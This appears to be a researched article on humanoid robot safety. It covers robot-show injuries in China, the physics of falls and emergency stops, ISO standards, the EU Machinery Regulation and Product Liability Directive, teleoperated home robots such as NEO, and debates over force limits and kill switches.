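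*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (紫牛新闻 [Ziniu News], 2026) gives the mother's account of the surveillance video. By her account, the robot was under a staff member's control when it approached the children, took two steps forward and spun round with its leg raised, while the girl stood still. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (Yangcheng Evening News, 2026) reports that local authorities later said staff had been rehearsing with the robot and had misjudged the safe distance.

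This is the closest thing to an official finding in any of these cases, but it covers only the staff's mistakes. When Ziniu News published its story, the family had repeatedly asked for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, but had received none of them. It is therefore still unclear whether the robot had any way to detect a child in front of it.

中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), describes a pattern of injuries caused by humanoid robots. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reports that a robot hit a child and kept dancing.

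| Date and place | What happened | Barrier | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Xiangyang | spinning kick during a rehearsal | none, according to the family | four lost teeth, three stitches |
| February 2026, Chengdu | robot left its planned path and walked into the crowd | none | an elderly spectator fell and was bruised |
| March 2026, Linyi | leg hit a boy during a martial-arts routine | cordon, which the boy crossed | injury, not described further |
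| March 2026, Shaanxi | arm hit a child during a dance | not reported | injury to the face |
| June 2026, Urumqi | kick during a martial-arts routine | none | pain, no serious injury |

The table can't show how often humanoids hurt people, because nobody has published how many hours they performed. SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) does cite an estimate of about 15,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025, more than 85% of them in China.

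### Why a standing robot can't just be switched off

A wheeled robot usually stays where it is when its power is cut. A two-legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls. The energy that a fall releases is mass × gravity × the distance its centre of mass drops. For a body of 70 kilograms whose centre drops 0.8 metres, this is

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules.

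The robot's fall would release as much energy as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from 5.6 metres. If the robot is 1.6 metres tall and topples without bending, its head hits the floor at about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A healthy adult might step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone using a walking frame probably could not.

Padding can still leave a large force on a person under the robot. Suppose that only a tenth of the energy, 55 joules, goes into the person, and that the padding and the person's body together compress by 5 centimetres. The average force is then 55 / 0.05 = 1,100 newtons, ten times the limit for steady pressure on an adult's abdomen. Reducing the robot's mass is more effective. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, and NEO, a home robot by the company 1X, about 30. With the same drop, NEO would release about 235 joules.

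Even the most advanced humanoid robots fall. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October 2026. A day earlier, the company had released a video of the same model kicking in a car door.

Engineers distinguish three ways to stop a machine: cutting the power at once, bringing the machine to a controlled stop and then cutting the power, and stopping it with the power still on. A standing humanoid needs one of the last two, because it would fall if its power were cut at once. It can stand still and keep balancing, or crouch and then switch off. After crouching, it has only 0.3 metres left to drop and releases about 200 joules, instead of the 550 it would release in a fall from standing.

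But crouching takes a second or two, during which the battery, leg motors, sensors and balance software all have to work. In many humanoids the balance software is itself a learned network, which is hard to verify.

### ISO 13482 and its list of hazards

ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, which include mobile servants, devices that support a person's body and robots that carry people. The revision widens the standard's scope to service robots in general.

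The standard follows the usual method of machine safety. The manufacturer lists the robot's foreseeable hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimates the risk of each one. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to reduce it through the design, for instance by using weaker motors. If that is not enough, it adds a protective device, such as a sensor that stops the arm when someone comes close. It then provides warnings and instructions for the risks that remain. Finally, it has to verify that each measure works.

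A child standing near a kicking robot is a foreseeable hazard. The manufacturer could limit the speed and force of the legs, the organiser could put up a fence, and both could warn spectators to keep back. Zhou Di, an engineer, told Yicai that many shows leave out limits on force and range of movement because the performance looks better. Zhou wants solid barriers wherever robots kick, compulsory force limits, emergency stops within easy reach and trained operators.

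Such measures are slowly becoming more common. Beijing has started a trial scheme that requires commercial robot shows to have a safety officer and an electronic fence that keeps the robots inside the performance area. Hong Kong legislators discussed regulating such robots two days after the Urumqi kick, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). A fence could probably have prevented most of the injuries in the table, even without any progress in how robots handle unforeseen situations.

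In a home, no fence separates the robot from people, so the list of hazards has to cover far more. ISO 13482 includes wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard and suggests making decisions more reliable or limiting the harm a wrong one can do. That category covers the plastic bowl on the hot stove, but the manufacturer still has to work out which wrong decisions the robot could make and which of them are dangerous.

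### A standard for robots that have to balance

ISO 13482 was written mainly for stable machines, so ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels. It is meant to address safety questions about falls, such as what counts as a safe stop. The project had reached a working draft in 2025. ISO normally allows up to three years for a project, so publication could come as late as 2028.

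In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoid robots to start working without fences within 18 months, by about April 2028, and considers the safety standards nowhere near ready. Companies such as Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and 1X already have large advance orders.

ISO 25785-1 covers only industrial mobile robots. An industrial site such as a warehouse has trained adults, marked lanes and a supervisor who can keep visitors out. A manufacturer of home robots could use the standard's rules on balance and stopping, but would still need evidence that the robot is safe in a kitchen with a crawling baby.

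### The European rules on self-evolving behaviour

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the binding rules for robots will come from Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike the directive, it explicitly covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning, which it calls "self-evolving".

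Under the regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include later hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year so that authorities can check them. Such data might have established what happened in Xiangyang.

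The limit on task and movement space works much like the fixed routes of the STRANDS robot. It suits a robot that only mops floors. For a humanoid sold as a general helper, the defined task might be "housework", which excludes very little and includes putting dishes on a stove.

The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that rely on machine learning. This applies only if the learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop. A learned policy that folds laundry does not need this assessment if a separate, conventional monitor is responsible for safety. Manufacturers have a good reason to choose that design, but if they do, nobody outside the company has to examine what the laundry policy might learn to do.

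The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" precisely. The term surely covers a robot that retrains itself every night, but it is less clear whether it covers a network with fixed weights that adapts through its memory, like the one that learned to walk with a locked knee.

Both the standard and the regulation rely on the word "foreseeable". A manufacturer has to deal with misuse, wear and intended learning if a competent engineer could have predicted them. Neither text can require a specific measure against a danger that nobody has thought of, but both can require general limits, such as limits on force or speed, that reduce the harm of a collision whatever its cause.

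A robot can harm people without touching them. In Macau in March 2026, a humanoid advertising a tutoring centre frightened a woman in her seventies. It never touched her, according to a police statement quoted by SOL, but she felt unwell and went to hospital. Psychological stress is much harder to measure than the force of a kick, but the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to consider it where people and machines share a space.

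### Home humanoids and their remote operators

Several companies have begun to put humanoid robots in homes. A July 2026 Mondaq article by a product liability lawyer lists Unitree's R1 at $4,900 and 1X's NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. Figure AI began testing its Figure 03 in homes in late 2025.

The Mondaq article says NEO is 60% to 70% autonomous when it ships. A remote operator in California with a virtual-reality headset does the rest, and can see into the customer's home while doing so. The article gives no source for the figure and doesn't specify whether it is a share of tasks, working time or something else.

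If it means working time, a fleet of 10,000 robots that each worked five hours a day would need 15,000 to 20,000 hours of remote operation a day, the work of about 1,900 to 2,500 people on eight-hour shifts. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to raise the robots' share of the work, and their behaviour in customers' homes will change as it does so.

A remote operator can help in situations the robot's designers did not foresee. An operator who sees a plastic bowl next to a glowing hotplate can recognize the danger without a rule about plastic and heat. But an operator can prevent an accident only while watching, and the most dangerous mistakes may happen when the robot's confidence is high enough for it to work alone. The connection can also fail, as it reportedly did in Beijing. A home robot therefore needs a safe way to continue or finish a movement without an operator.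 If the connection drops while it is holding a pan of hot oil, it should put the pan down somewhere safe rather than freeze or crouch.

Remote operation also makes safety records harder to interpret. If a robot works for 1,000 hours without causing harm but a person controls it for 350 of them, only the other 650 hours are evidence about the robot's own behaviour. Those hours are probably easier, too, because the operator takes over the difficult tasks.

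### Who pays when the robot has learned something new

In the United States, an injured person can claim that a product's design was dangerous, that the particular unit was badly made, or that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. The Mondaq article argues that learning makes a design claim difficult. Suppose a robot learns over three months to swing its arm round quickly when it fetches laundry, and the arm hits a visitor. The robot didn't do this when it left the factory, so the court has to decide which version counts as the design. To show what happened, the visitor needs the robot's sensor data and the exact version of its software at that moment, which the manufacturer may well consider a trade secret.

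A claim for failure to warn may be easier. The manufacturer knew that the robot would keep learning and could have warned customers that it might misinterpret commands or fail to distinguish a child from an adult. But a warning does little good if the robot hits a visitor who never read the manual.

European law deals with learning more directly. A new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software as a product. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls. However, it can usually avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Companies are likely to try this defence when a robot does something unforeseen.

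In China, the lawyer Luo Sikai told Yicai that liability normally falls on whoever operated the robot, unless there is evidence that the product was defective. After a road accident, the police issue a report that divides responsibility, but no comparable body exists for robot accidents, so the injured person has to go to court. In Xiangyang, the operating company offered 20,000 yuan (about 3,000 dollars) on top of medical costs, while the family wanted 150,000 yuan. They settled only after the case became public, more than nine months after the kick.

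Insurers also have trouble covering humanoid robots. Luo notes that there is hardly any record of past claims from which to calculate premiums, and that each new generation of robots differs from the last. According to the Mondaq article, typical product liability policies were probably not written for a device that changes its behaviour after sale.

### The makers' case and the critics' case

Manufacturers of home humanoids can argue that they have made severe injuries unlikely, whatever the cause. Their robots are light, soft on the outside and limited in force, and a person can take over when the software can't handle a situation. Figure 03, for example, has foam-padded limbs and fingertips that can detect a force as small as the weight of 3 grams.

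Mint's columnist Mala Bhargava replies that limiting a robot's force also limits its usefulness, since a robot that can't use force can't carry a suitcase. NEO's low mass reduces the energy of a fall, but a robot that falls while carrying a 20-kilogram suitcase brings the suitcase down too.

Koetsier also quotes a different objection from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that a company earns trust by showing that it collects every unexpected situation and failure and trains its robots on them. Developers of self-driving cars have spent more than ten years and billions of dollars on such systems, and Cass puts humanoids about a decade behind. iMerit sells this kind of data work, so Cass has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, the point about evidence is sound, because a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do under good conditions, and even thousands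 of hours without harm would rule out only fairly high accident rates.

Bhargava also wants every home robot to have a physical switch that cuts power to its motors without relying on Wi-Fi, the cloud or an app. Such a switch would have helped the engineers in Beijing. But if a frightened customer presses it while a 70-kilogram robot is standing over a child, the robot will fall on the child. A better switch would also work without a network, but would make the robot step back and crouch before cutting the power. A second cut-off would work immediately, for use when the robot is already on the floor.
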